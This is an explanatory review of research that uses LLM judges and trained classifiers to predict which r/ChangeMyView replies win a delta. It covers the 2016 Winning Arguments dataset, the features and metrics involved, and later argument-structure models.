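# Using large language models to judge whether a reply will change the original poster's view

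## What the model is asked, and how its answer is checked

Researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict whether an argument will change a particular reader's mind. The model reads an online post stating an opinion and a reply arguing against it, then judges whether the reply is likely to change the poster's view.

Such judgements have practical uses. Social scientists use LLMs as stand-ins for people in simulated debates and elections, and Chen, Chen and Li (2026) warn in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that these simulations go wrong if the models yield to different arguments than people do. Developers also want to know how persuasive their own models are. Trials with human subjects are expensive, and hard to justify when they involve manipulation or fraud, so many tests use a second model as the judge, as Dementaviciute,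 Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) describe in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. An LLM that is instructed to rate or compare texts is called an LLM judge. Its verdicts are worth little unless someone can check them, and most researchers have used one internet forum to do so.

### The forum and its deltas

r/ChangeMyView is a community on the discussion site Reddit, and it opened in January 2013. A person who wants to hear the case against an opinion writes a post, with a title that begins "CMV:". Researchers call this person the original poster, or OP. According to the rules that Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, reproduce, the OP must actually hold the view and be open to changing it, must explain the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters, and must be available to start answering people within three hours. Anyone may respond. A direct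 response to the post, which researchers call a root reply, has to challenge some aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. The rules forbid rudeness, and they also forbid accusing the OP of being unwilling to change.

An OP whose view has changed answers the responsible reply with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes an OP who argued that hospitals should force overweight people to lose weight, since they make anorexic patients gain it. A commenter pointed out that hospitals admit anorexic patients for immediate dangers such as dehydration and heart failure, and treat overweight patients in immediate danger the same way. The OP awarded a delta and wrote that this addressed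 "a small part of what I've been thinking".

Any user may award a delta, including a bystander, but researchers usually keep only the OP's. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) does this, and *Change My Frame* (2024) keeps only deltas that the OP gave to root replies. Whole discussions succeed more often than single replies do. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) covers about 100,000 posts with 5.8 million replies, and roughly 1% of those replies received a delta. Tan and colleagues found that about 30% of OPs changed their view in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the OP.

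Deltas are useful to researchers because they come from the person whose view was being challenged and apply to one reply rather than the whole discussion. Several people also try to change the same person's mind about the same stated reasons. Researchers can therefore compare a matched pair, which is two replies to one post, one with a delta and one without, while holding the reader and the topic fixed. A decade after the first of these studies, *ARGUS* (2026), which concerns storytelling in arguments, still relies on the forum because the delta is an explicit signal from the user. The drawback is that OPs are an unusual population, since they have volunteered to hear objections and most people in an argument have not.

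### Sound, persuasive, or effective on this reader

A model judging an argument may be estimating any of three things, and prompts do not always make clear which. The first is soundness. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects definitions, and by one of them an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. An argument can meet that definition without convincing anyone. The second is rated persuasiveness, which is how persuasive readers say a text is. The third is whether the text changed this particular OP's view, which is the only one of the three that a delta records.

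A reply can be well argued without changing the OP's view. In an invented example, someone posts "CMV: My city should make its buses free", arguing that fares keep poor people at home. Someone replies that fares pay for the night buses, and that the poorest workers are the ones who travel at night. The reasoning may be sound and a panel of readers may rate it highly, but the OP may keep their view because they had thought about night buses before posting. A much weaker reply could win the delta because it happens to mention the route the OP takes to work.

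Ratings carry some information about changed minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correction for measurement error. That leaves more than four fifths of the variation in attitude unexplained. When such a correlation is measured across readers of a single message, it shows that people who rate the message highly also tend to agree with it, but not that the better-rated of two messages will change more minds.

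Musi and colleagues found the same gap when they tested the old rhetorical advice to grant the opponent a point before disagreeing. On r/ChangeMyView, such concessions were almost equally common in replies that won a delta and replies that did not. In a collection of Yahoo News comments that outsiders had labelled as persuasive or not, a preliminary analysis found more concessions in those labelled persuasive. The outsiders were labelling persuasive language or an intent to persuade, and had no opinion of their own at stake.

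Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise earlier checks of automated judges against human data. They report strong agreement for methods that score arguments and mixed agreement for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. So if a researcher asks a model how persuasive a reply is and then marks the answer against deltas, which record changes of view, some of the misses will come from that difference, even if the model reads the reply well.

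### Four forms of the question

In the simplest form, the model reads the post and one reply and answers yes or no. For the night-bus reply, it might answer yes, meaning that the reply earns a delta. Chen and colleagues used this form with two wordings. In the first, the model is told that it is the OP and asked whether the reply has changed its view. In the second, it predicts the OP's reaction as an outside observer. Both wordings also require a short justification.

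A score from 1 to 10 allows finer distinctions. The night-bus reply might get a 7, and a rival reply that says only "nothing is ever free" might get a 4. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, asked for persuasiveness scores in this way. The model sees one reply at a time (independent scoring), and the researcher takes the reply with the higher score as the model's pick. In some of the paper's versions, the model did not see the original post, so it could judge only how persuasive the reply looked by itself.

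Direct comparison puts both replies into one prompt and asks which is more persuasive. For the bus post, the answer might be "the first". Labruna and colleagues tried this form before using scores, but abandoned it because their models tended to pick the second reply regardless of its content, a tendency called position bias. A common precaution is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine methods, two of which do this.

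The remaining form asks for a probability. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, cut each discussion off at a random point and asked versions of Meta's Llama 3 model whether the OP would change their opinion, with the answer on a scale from 1 to 10. They converted an answer $k$ into a probability by

$$p = \frac{k-1}{9},$$

so that 1 becomes zero, 10 becomes certainty, and a 4 for the night-bus reply becomes one chance in three. The scale looks just like the persuasiveness scale, but the numbers mean different things. A reply could deserve an 8 as a piece of persuasion and still have little chance against a stubborn OP.

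These forms also differ in difficulty. A model answering yes or no needs a threshold for how persuasive a reply must be to change someone's view, which it doesn't need when choosing between two replies. Suppose a model would score the night-bus reply 7 and its rival 6, and says yes to anything above 5. If only the night-bus reply earned the delta, the model chooses correctly between the two, but when asked about each separately, it says yes to both and is wrong about the rival. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tasks when half the replies earned a delta, but 60% on one task isn't equivalent to 60% on the other.

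### Prompted judges and trained classifiers

An LLM judge usually works zero-shot, meaning that it gets instructions but no worked examples or training on the task. It relies on its general training to judge persuasion. By contrast, a classifier like the one Tan and colleagues built in 2016 is trained on thousands of replies whose outcomes are known. The researcher turns each reply into a set of features, such as its length, the number of links in it, or how many words it shares with the post. An algorithm then finds the weights that best separate the replies that earned a delta from those that did not.

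A classifier will learn any pattern that correlates with deltas on this forum, including local habits that would mean nothing elsewhere. But it also learns from the data where to set the threshold for predicting a delta, which a prompted LLM has to set without that training. Either method's score can be inflated. A classifier may memorise its examples, so researchers should measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on replies not used in training. A prompted LLM's general training data may have included the discussions and their outcomes, since many studies use public threads from 2013 to 2015. To rule this out, Labruna and colleagues repeated their test on a different persuasion dataset, released after their models' training data ended.

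Some systems combine an LLM with a second model. The same team fed a prompted model's scores into a small neural network that they had trained on the deltas. Freeborn and colleagues had an LLM label the rhetorical strategies in each reply, then used a regression to weight the labels.

### Accuracy, error rates and kappa

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the record. It doesn't show which way a judge errs, but the true and false positive rates do. The true positive rate is the share of delta-winning replies that get a yes from the judge, and the false positive rate is the share of replies without a delta that also get a yes.

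Picture 200 replies, 100 of them with a delta. A credulous judge says yes to 80 of the winners and also to 62 of the losers. It is right about 80 winners and 38 losers, which makes 118 out of 200, or 59%. A sceptical judge says yes to only 30 winners and 12 losers. It is right 30 plus 88 times, and so it too scores 59%. (Some papers, Chen and colleagues among them, also give each kind of error as a share of all judgements. In a half-and-half set that share has to be doubled to give the error rate for winners or losers alone.)

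Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, which here is the accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of yeses at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

When half the replies earned a delta, the formula shrinks. Let the judge say yes to a share $q$ of all replies. Random yeses would land on delta-winning replies in $q/2$ of all cases, and random noes would land on the others in $(1-q)/2$. The sum is one half whatever $q$ is, so a judge cannot raise or lower the chance level by being generous or strict. Writing $A$ for accuracy,

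$$\kappa = \frac{A - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = 2A - 1.$$

The highest kappa that Chen and colleagues obtained was 0.178. Their data consist of 3,016 matched pairs, so half the judgements concern a reply with a delta, and the accuracy is $(1 + 0.178)/2 = 0.589$, about nine percentage points better than chance. The credulous and sceptical judges both have a kappa of 0.18, which in a balanced set equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (0.80 − 0.62 and 0.30 − 0.12). The conversion from kappa to accuracy fails when the set is unbalanced. If one reply in a hundred receives a delta, a judge that always predicts no delta is 99% accurate but has a kappa of zero.

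### What a delta misses

All these figures assume that a delta shows whether the OP's view changed. An OP can change their mind without saying so, or change it a week later, when the thread is no longer active. Freeborn and colleagues think deltas probably undercount partial, private and delayed shifts. If a reply changes the OP's view but gets no delta, the data record it as a failure, and a judge that said yes to it is marked wrong. If 10 of the 100 losing replies above had in fact changed the OP's view, a judge that knew exactly what the OP thought would score 95%. The real number can't be counted from the forum, which has no record of these unreported changes.

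Some replies go without a delta because the OP never read them. Tan and colleagues tried to limit this by using only discussions in which at least three unsuccessful lines of argument came before the OP's last comment. They also found that, in discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. One possible reason is that a latecomer repeats a point that has already earned a delta, which no judge could detect from the late reply alone.

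Deltas can also overstate how much a view has changed. Under the rule, an OP should award one if their view has changed "in some way", whether they abandon a position or give up a detail. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, modifications, and concessions in which the OP grants a good point without really changing sides, but a delta can mark any of these. The hospital delta looks like one of the smaller changes. This affects how judges are scored, because the prompts that Chen and colleagues wrote reserve a delta for "a total shift or a substantial adjustment". A model that followed those instructions exactly might well answer no for the hospital reply and be marked wrong.

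Persuasion on the forum sometimes takes several exchanges. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the delta went directly to a root reply, so that each label would reflect a single text. An opening reply that won over the OP two comments later therefore cannot count as a success, and it can appear as the failed half of a matched pair, a source of noise that they acknowledge. Tan and colleagues found that a challenger's chances were better after some back-and-forth with the OP, although by the fifth reply the chances had fallen to about one in 3,000. They therefore ran their prediction test twice, once on the root reply alone and once on everything the challenger wrote in the exchange.

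## The 2016 classifier built on wording and overlap with the post

Tan and colleagues at Cornell University tested how well a reply's wording predicts whether it will change the OP's view. They trained a classifier on pairs of similar replies to the same OP, and it picked the successful reply in 65.1% of the pairs it had not seen. The classifier mostly counts words and cannot follow an argument. Researchers still test newer methods, including LLM judges, on the team's dataset, usually called Winning Arguments.

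### Collecting discussions and pairing replies

The team collected discussions from the forum's opening in January 2013 to the end of August 2015. They trained the classifier on the 18,363 discussions that began before 8 May 2015, which contained about 1.1 million posts and replies, and held out the 2,263 later ones for testing. They allowed themselves only one run on the held-out data, so that they could not keep adjusting the classifier until it happened to do well there.

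Two replies to one post often attack different parts of the view, so one may win because it makes the better point, however it is phrased. The team wanted to study phrasing, so they paired each reply that won a delta with the unsuccessful reply in the same discussion that had the most similar vocabulary, assuming that people who use the same words are making roughly the same point. They left out discussions with fewer than ten challengers and opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only ask the OP for clarification. This produced 3,456 training pairs and 807 held-out pairs.

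Ideally the two replies in a pair would have matched in both vocabulary and length, but the team did not have enough data for that. They prioritized vocabulary because annotators in a pilot found pairs with similar vocabulary easier to compare than pairs of equal length. As a result, the winning reply is often the longer one, and much of the later argument about this dataset concerns how much length explains the results.

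### Overlap, step by step

The team measured similarity of vocabulary by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words that occur in either:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two texts, so each word counts once however often it appears. For the pairing, the team first removed stopwords, which are common grammatical words such as "the" and "at".

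Take two invented sentences from an argument about bus fares:

- "Fares trap poor people at home."
- "Fares fund the night buses that poor people ride."

Without stopwords, the first has five words (fares, trap, poor, people, home) and the second has seven (fares, fund, night, buses, poor, people, ride). They share "fares", "poor" and "people", and have nine distinct words between them, so the Jaccard overlap is 3/9, or one third. The overlap ranges from 0, when no words are shared, to 1, when all of them are.

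The same arithmetic can compare a reply with the original post, and the team called the resulting features "interplay". If $A$ is now the reply and $O$ the post, there are four of these measures:

- the number of shared words, $|A \cap O|$
- the share of the reply's words that also occur in the post, $|A \cap O|/|A|$, called the reply fraction
- the share of the post's words that also occur in the reply, $|A \cap O|/|O|$, called the OP fraction
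- the Jaccard overlap

The team calculated each one three times, for stopwords, for the remaining "content words" and for all words together, which makes twelve features.

If the first bus sentence is the post and the second is the reply, the reply fraction is 3/7 and the OP fraction is 3/5. If the reply then continues with "Abolish fares and drivers lose evening shifts," it gains five new content words and repeats "fares". The number of shared words stays at three and the OP fraction at 3/5, but the reply fraction falls to 3/12 and the Jaccard overlap to 3/14. A longer reply can therefore look less similar to the post simply because it contains more words, so any finding about overlap should be checked against length.

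### Style

The other features describe the reply alone. Some count words, sentences, paragraphs, links, question marks, pronouns, or phrases such as "for example". Others count hedges, which are expressions of uncertainty like "it could be the case", and formatting such as italics and bullet points. For many of these, the team used both the raw count and the count divided by the reply's length.

Four more features come from published lists in which people rated individual words. Arousal is how intense an emotion a word carries, low for "librarian" and high for "terrorism". Valence is how pleasant the word's meaning is, concreteness is whether it names something people can perceive, and dominance is how much control it suggests. A reply's score on each feature is the average over its content words, so an angry writer and one calmly discussing terrorism can get similar arousal scores.

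The team combined the features using logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. They also added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. For comparison, they trained one classifier on length alone and another on a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in the reply, ignoring word order.

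### Two replies about speed limits

Tan and colleagues illustrate the task with a post arguing that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. The OP's main reason is that people drive better when they feel comfortable and aren't worrying about the speed limit or the police. The OP makes exceptions for places such as school zones and accepts that weaving through traffic at 90 mph should stay illegal.

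One challenger responds with a numbered list of three problems. The law would be subjective because nobody could say where reckless driving begins. Drivers would find it hard to judge when to pass other cars on unpredictable roads. Insurers and courts could not decide who was to blame for an accident, which the challenger illustrates with two drivers accusing each other.

The other challenger argues that speed limits protect people because drivers know what to expect from each other. They ask the OP to imagine everyone they pass in a day choosing their own speed, with one driver going 35 mph and another wanting to go 65 in the same lane. The challenger adds that on a highway, a driver going 65 would catch up with a car going 40 almost before they could react.

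The second reply won the delta. The most obvious difference for a classifier is length, about 190 words against 110. The winner also addresses the OP as "you" more often, as winning replies generally do. It asks only two questions where the loser asks four, although winning replies have more question marks on average. Neither reply contains a link. Overlap with the post is little help, because roughly a fifth of the content words in each reply also occur in the post (the exact figure depends on the list of stopwords). The classifier's most useful features would therefore do little to separate this pair, and it would have to rely mostly on length.

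A human reader might explain the result differently. The OP had argued that comfortable drivers are safe drivers. The second reply answers this directly, since a driver can be comfortable at 40 mph and still endanger everyone doing 65. The first reply is mostly about enforcement, which the OP had not offered as a reason. Whether this difference decided the result is a guess, but the features could not capture it, because they record that a reply contains "driver" and "lane" but not which of the OP's reasons it answers.

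### How well the features predict

On the 807 held-out pairs, using only the opening replies, the classifier was correct 65.1% of the time with the interplay features and 59.6% with the bag of words, a difference of about 44 pairs. Length alone scored about 60%, so the bag of words was no better than a word count. Adding the style features, or combining all the features, made little difference to the interplay score.

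Because length was so predictive, the team repeated the test after cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Length alone then scored 50%, since both replies were equally long. The interplay features still scored about 64%, while the style features lost much of their accuracy. The overlap result is therefore not just the arithmetic effect in the bus example, where extra words dilute the ones that the reply shares with the post.

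The team also checked each feature separately on the training pairs, with a correction for testing so many at once. The main results for opening replies were:

| Feature | In winning replies | With both replies cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | higher | equal by design |
| Share of the reply's content words found in the post | lower | still lower |
| Links | more | still more |
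| Emotional intensity (arousal) | lower | still lower |
| Hedges | more | no significant difference |
| "For example" and similar phrases | more | no significant difference |
| Positive words | more | fewer |

A feature's effect may be real even if it weakens in the last column, since cutting a reply may remove the part that mattered. But the results for new vocabulary, links and calm language are more reliable.

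New vocabulary is the strongest of these. Winning replies used more content words that the OP had not used, and Tan and colleagues suggest that such words can signal new information or a new perspective. A reply that changed the subject would also use more of these words, but the pairing limits this effect because the losing reply has a similar vocabulary. The team also reports that winning replies resemble the post more closely in their stopwords, but this finding is less certain. Winning replies have a higher Jaccard overlap for stopwords but a lower reply fraction, and the Jaccard result reverses when both replies are equally long.

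On this forum, replies with more links did better, which is relevant to the "backfire effect", the idea that contrary evidence only strengthens a conviction. But the OPs had asked to hear the other side, so the result is weak evidence about how people who hadn't asked would respond. The classifier also counts links without checking what they lead to, so a link to a careful study and a link to a joke have the same value.

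The difference in emotional intensity is consistent but very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for winning and losing replies in each quarter of the text all lie between about 0.396 and 0.402. Winning replies opened more calmly than losing ones. No reader would notice a gap that small in a single reply, but it shows up over thousands of pairs.

Hedging may make an argument look weak or make it easier to accept. Winners hedged more, but they were also longer and so had more room for hedges. The paper's results on clarity are inconclusive. Its readability score, which estimates the school grade needed to follow a text, did not differ significantly between winning and losing opening replies. For whole exchanges, the paper's text describes the winners as more complex, but its table of results gives them a lower grade level, which would mean they were simpler.

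Accuracy was higher when the classifier used everything a challenger had written in an exchange with the OP. Length alone then gave 66% accuracy, and the interplay features gave about 70%. But a challenger writes more when the OP keeps answering, and an OP who keeps answering may already be interested. Length therefore partly reflects the OP's behaviour, which someone predicting from the opening reply would not yet know.

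### Timing, persistence and reputation

Some factors associated with success have nothing to do with wording. The first two challengers, for example, were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Regular users might be both quicker and better at arguing, so Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with first-time participants and found that arriving early still helped. But order of arrival would be of little use to a classifier on the matched pairs, since it alone was right on only 54.3% of the training pairs.

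Back-and-forth with the OP was associated with success only when the exchange was short. None of the 129 challengers who wrote six or more replies received a delta. Tan and colleagues suggest that short exchanges signal interest, while long ones signal futile insistence.

The chance that somebody would change the OP's view rose with the number of challengers, though each additional one eventually added little. This could be because of the pressure of numbers or because more people bring more arguments. To separate the two, the team looked at threads of two to four replies under a single opening reply, where people usually discuss the same argument. Threads with one challenger changed the OP's view more often than threads with several. That counts against the pressure of numbers, unless the opening replies that attract several challengers are weaker to begin with.

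People who made more attempts had a higher success rate. Practice doesn't seem to be the reason, because among people with at least 16 attempts, the success rate was no higher in the last quarter of their attempts than in the first. Good persuaders may post more because they succeed, or experienced users may choose harder posts as they improve, which would hide any progress.

Reputation also matters, according to *Influence via Ethos* (2020), which covers more than a million debates over seven years on a platform that records successful persuasion. Ten additional reputation points raised the probability of success by 31% relative to the platform's average. If the average were 3%, the new figure would be just under 4%. The estimate accounts for the text of the argument, so it reflects the advantage the same words would have coming from a user with a higher reputation. A judge that reads only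 the post and the reply has no information about the replier's reputation.

### Can the post alone show whether its author will budge?

Most OPs award no delta, even in active discussions. If a post showed that its author was unlikely to change their view, challengers could skip it and a judge could lower its estimate before reading any replies. Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the post alone whether its author would change their view. They trained on 10,743 posts and tested on 1,529. Every post had at least ten challengers and at least one response from the OP, so that a view would not count as resistant merely because nobody had tried to change it. They also removed posts that contained the word "changed", since OPs sometimes edit a post afterwards to announce the outcome.

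Always predicting "no change" would be right about 70% of the time, so the team used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post whose author later awarded a delta than to a randomly chosen one whose author did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.54, so it would rank about 54 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

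People found this hard too. In a pilot study, annotators saw two posts and had to say which author was open to change. They were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The signal in the original post is weak but fairly intuitive. OPs who later changed their view wrote "I" more often and "we" less often, used calmer and slightly happier words, and divided their reasons into more paragraphs. "Help" and "please" were signs of openness, while "anyone", "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were signs of resistance. OPs changed their views about food and books more easily than their views about government or sex, but adding topics to the classifier did not improve its predictions.

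Later attempts to predict an OP's openness from the post have done only a little better. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, raised the AUC from 0.53 with a bag of words to 0.57 with a neural network that takes sentence order into account. Information from outside the post helped more. Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, used a program that infers personality traits from vocabulary to analyze up to 1,000 words of each OP's earlier Reddit activity. The traits alone gave an AUC of 0.64 on the part of the original collection where OPs had enough history, compared with 0.56 for the words of the post. On a larger collection of their own, the figures were 0.62 and 0.52.

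No single trait explains this. Of the five standard personality traits, agreeableness correlated most strongly with resistance, at only 0.075, and Al-Khatib and colleagues conclude that any effect must come from a complicated combination of traits. Even so, an OP's earlier writing is evidently a better guide to their openness to persuasion than the post is, and an LLM judge that sees only the post lacks that information.

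### Why none of this shows what causes a change of view

Tan and colleagues say they do not claim causal explanations for any of their observations. The two replies in each matched pair address the same OP and post, and roughly the same topic, but different people wrote them, and those people may differ in knowledge, effort, reputation and when they joined the discussion.

Links may be correlated with success without causing it. Someone who adds a source to a reply has probably looked the subject up, and may therefore have a better argument. Replies with links would then succeed more often even if the OP never clicked on them, and adding a link to a poor reply would not help. Length and paragraphs could also reflect effort. Back-and-forth may be correlated with success because OPs who are already wavering are more willing to keep talking.

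To measure the effect of a link, a researcher would have to show the same reply to OPs with or without the link, chosen at random. Nobody did this on the forum between 2013 and 2015. *Influence via Ethos* addresses the same problem for reputation statistically, using a measure of the competition a user faced in past debates to isolate differences in reputation that do not come from skill. Its 31% figure is therefore an estimate of a causal effect, but it is valid only if past competition affects present success solely through reputation. The 2016 features have no comparable support, so they may help predict a delta without showing what would earn one.

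### The score that later methods have to beat

Other researchers have reproduced the result. Hidey and McKeown obtained 59.6% for the bag of words and 65.2% for the interplay features on the same task. Adding their neural network to the interplay features raised the score to 69.0%. In October 2026, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin reran the 2016 features in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* and got 63.75%, still the best score in their comparison.

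The features did much worse when Al-Khatib and colleagues tried them on their larger collection, which runs to 2017. They matched each winning comment with an unsuccessful one of similar length instead of similar vocabulary. Length alone fell to 51.9%, about what always answering yes would score, since 51.7% of the test comments had earned a delta. The interplay features fell to 57.8%. Matching on length explains the first drop, but the second may have another cause, because Al-Khatib and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each comment, which is harder than choosing between two comments as the 2016 classifier did. Their result still suggests that the 65% figure depends on how the 2016 test was built and isn't a general measure of how predictable persuasion is.

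Papers that draw on the same discussions therefore don't always have comparable scores. Labruna and colleagues kept all 4,263 original pairs and tested on the same 807, so their results can be compared with the 2016 classifier's 65.1%. Chen and colleagues went back to the full discussions and paired each winning reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Two such replies may make quite different points, which makes the choice easier for a judge that can recognise the better point. Random pairing also removes the control on subject matter that the 2016 pairing was meant to provide.

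## Classifiers that read argument structure, narrative and the fit between post and reply

Later classifiers use more information about the argument than the word counts used in 2016. They match sentences in the reply with sentences in the post, label claims and evidence, or measure how much the reply tells a story. On r/ChangeMyView, classifiers with information about the argument's structure usually gained about one percentage point or less over classifiers that used only the words.

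### Claims, premises and the links between them

A claim is a statement the writer wants the reader to accept, and a premise is a reason or piece of evidence for it. In the invented bus post, "my city should make its buses free" is a claim and "fares keep poor people at home" is a premise. A reply can attack the claim, as "fares pay for the night buses" does, or the premise, as "poor residents already ride free" would. Argument mining is the attempt to find claims, premises and the links between them automatically.

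Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019), in *Changing Views*, first used signal words to find claims and premises. If a sentence had the form "X because Y", their program labelled X a claim and Y a premise, and it labelled whatever followed "I think that" a claim. On 20 discussions that three linguists had annotated by hand, 97% of the claim labels from these rules were correct, but the rules found only 22% of all claims and 12% of all premises. The program then looked for sentences grammatically similar to those it had already labelled. This raised the share of claims it found to 41% but lowered the share of correct claim labels to 68%.

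Researchers usually combine these two percentages in one score, F1, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the program's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. The full program scored 0.51 for claims and 0.37 for premises, where 1 is perfect.

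Small language models trained on annotated examples do better. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, reached an F1 of 0.855 when sorting segments of forum comments into claims, premises and neither. They also labelled each premise as an appeal to reason (logos), to emotions and beliefs (pathos) or to the writer's character (ethos), and each claim as an interpretation, a rational or emotional evaluation, an agreement or a disagreement. These finer labels are harder to predict, with an F1 of 0.65 for premises and about 0.70 for claims, so a persuasion classifier that uses them will have some wrong labels in its input.

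### Which sentences in a post are vulnerable

Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018) used no labels for claims or premises in *Attentive Interaction Model*. They had read a sample of discussions and noticed that challengers who corrected a detail often failed, even when the correction was valid. In one discussion, the OP argued that DNA tests were worthless because they never showed a dog to be purebred and because one had described the OP's mother as a quarter black. One challenger explained how the mother's result could be right and did not win a delta. Another won a delta after explaining the technical limits of DNA testing and why these did not make it worthless.

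The team's neural network tries to learn which sentences in a post are worth answering. It works in five steps:

1. It converts each sentence of the post and of the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It gives each sentence $i$ of the post a vulnerability score $g_i$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: $a_i = e^{g_i} / \sum_k e^{g_k}$.
3. It compares every sentence $i$ of the post with every sentence $j$ of the reply. Each comparison produces a few numbers, $v_{ij}$, which ideally stand for kinds of interaction such as disagreement.
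4. For each sentence of the post, it keeps only the highest value of each number, $u_i = \max_j v_{ij}$, because a reply needs to address a point only once.
5. It adds these up using the vulnerability weights, $u = \sum_i a_i u_i$, and calculates the probability of a delta from the total. The best version also uses the frequencies of words and short phrases in the reply.

Suppose the bus post has two sentences, "fares keep poor people at home" with a weight of 0.8 and "other cities have done it" with a weight of 0.2. To keep the example simple, let each comparison produce a single number. A reply that scores 0.9 against the first sentence and 0.1 against the second gets a total of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the two scores reversed, the total is 0.26. The network learns the weights during training by adjusting them to better predict deltas, without any labels for which sentences are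 vulnerable.

Jo and colleagues used the 2016 collection, but took every comment that the OP had answered, including comments deep in a discussion. They trained their network on 42,710 of these comments, from the seven topics where OPs awarded deltas most freely, and tested it on 7,356 from the same topics, of which 509 had earned a delta. The network reached an AUC of 0.720. A logistic regression that used only the words and phrases of the reply reached 0.709, and 0.711 with the overlap measures from 2016 added. The first difference is statistically significant, but the second is not.

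The vulnerability weights improved the network, whose AUC fell to 0.695 without them. They did not help on 13 topics that were absent from training, where the network scored 0.694 and the plain regression 0.696. Jo and colleagues expected something like this, because the kinds of reasoning open to attack may differ from topic to topic.

Edits made after a comment wins may also inflate the regression's score. "Delta", "deltas" and "thanks" are among the terms that it associates most strongly with success. The team interprets "thanks" as a sign of politeness, but challengers can edit a winning comment, perhaps to thank the OP for the delta, and the text would then reveal the result. The best version of the network uses the same word frequencies, so such edits would inflate its score too.

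The weights do seem meaningful. For 30 posts, an annotator who did not know which replies had succeeded marked the two sentences that each reply addressed. Sentences addressed by successful replies had higher weights on average. In one example, a post argued against including trigonometry in the SAT, the American college entrance test. The network gave more weight to the post's sentences about college admission than to those about algebra and geometry. The successful reply discussed what selective colleges look for, and the unsuccessful one argued that geometry includes trigonometry. The network ranked them correctly, giving the successful reply a probability of 7.3% and the other 3.9%.

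### A high score that includes the OP's own answer

Dutta and colleagues also built a persuasion classifier, and its F1 of 0.79 looks far better than any result above. Its input is a chain of comments that starts with the post and follows one line of discussion downwards. One layer of the network combines words into sentences, the next combines sentences into comments, and the last processes the comments in order and predicts whether the chain led to a delta. The network gives each sentence a weight, and it is trained at the same time to predict the score each comment received from Reddit users' votes. Without the sentence weights, F1 was 0.73. The test set had 15,304 chains, of which 2,239 were successful.

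These chains include the OP's replies. In the example that Dutta and colleagues analyse, the highest-weighted sentence is from the OP's closing comment and contains the phrase "changed my view". The network also mistook OP phrases like "you may be correct but" for concessions. Much of the 0.79 therefore probably reflects how well the network recognises an OP's announcement of a changed view, which is much easier than predicting the change from the challenger's argument. The team calls this recognition task "detection". In a separate forecasting test, the network received only the first few comments of longer chains. Its performance rose sharply between the fifth and seventh comments, by which point the OP has usually had several chances to react.

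The network wasn't trained to find argumentative sentences, but the sentences it weighted above 0.5 matched the linguists' annotations with an F1 of 0.72. Of the argumentative sentences with the highest weights, 87% contained a premise and 39% a claim, and Dutta and colleagues infer that an argument's influence comes from its premises. But the annotated discussions contain almost twice as many premises as claims, so most of this difference would appear even if the weights were unrelated to whether a sentence contained a premise or a claim. The persuasion classifier never received the claims and premises extracted by argument mining, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have improved it.

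### What labels add to the words

In 2018, Hidey and McKeown compared a version of their network that used only the words of the reply with one that also used labels. The labels marked how each sentence relates to the one before it, such as cause or concession, and the type of event or situation the words describe. On the 807 matched pairs from 2016, the labels raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.5% for opening replies, or about four pairs, and from 70.8% to 71.5% for full exchanges. The version without labels already processed the sentences in order, so it may have learned some of this structure anyway.

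Sudharsan and Pacheco tested whether labels help when a classifier moves to a new kind of text. They inserted markers before each segment to show whether it was a claim or a premise and, in one version, of which type. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort comments into successful, unsuccessful and neutral, where neutral means that the comment makes no argument. The training data were 7,500 forum comments, divided equally among the three classes. The F1 scores were:

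| Tested on | Words only | With claim and premise labels | With labels and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| US Supreme Court arguments | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.331 |
| Arguments on general topics, from Anthropic | 0.292 | 0.319 | 0.344 |

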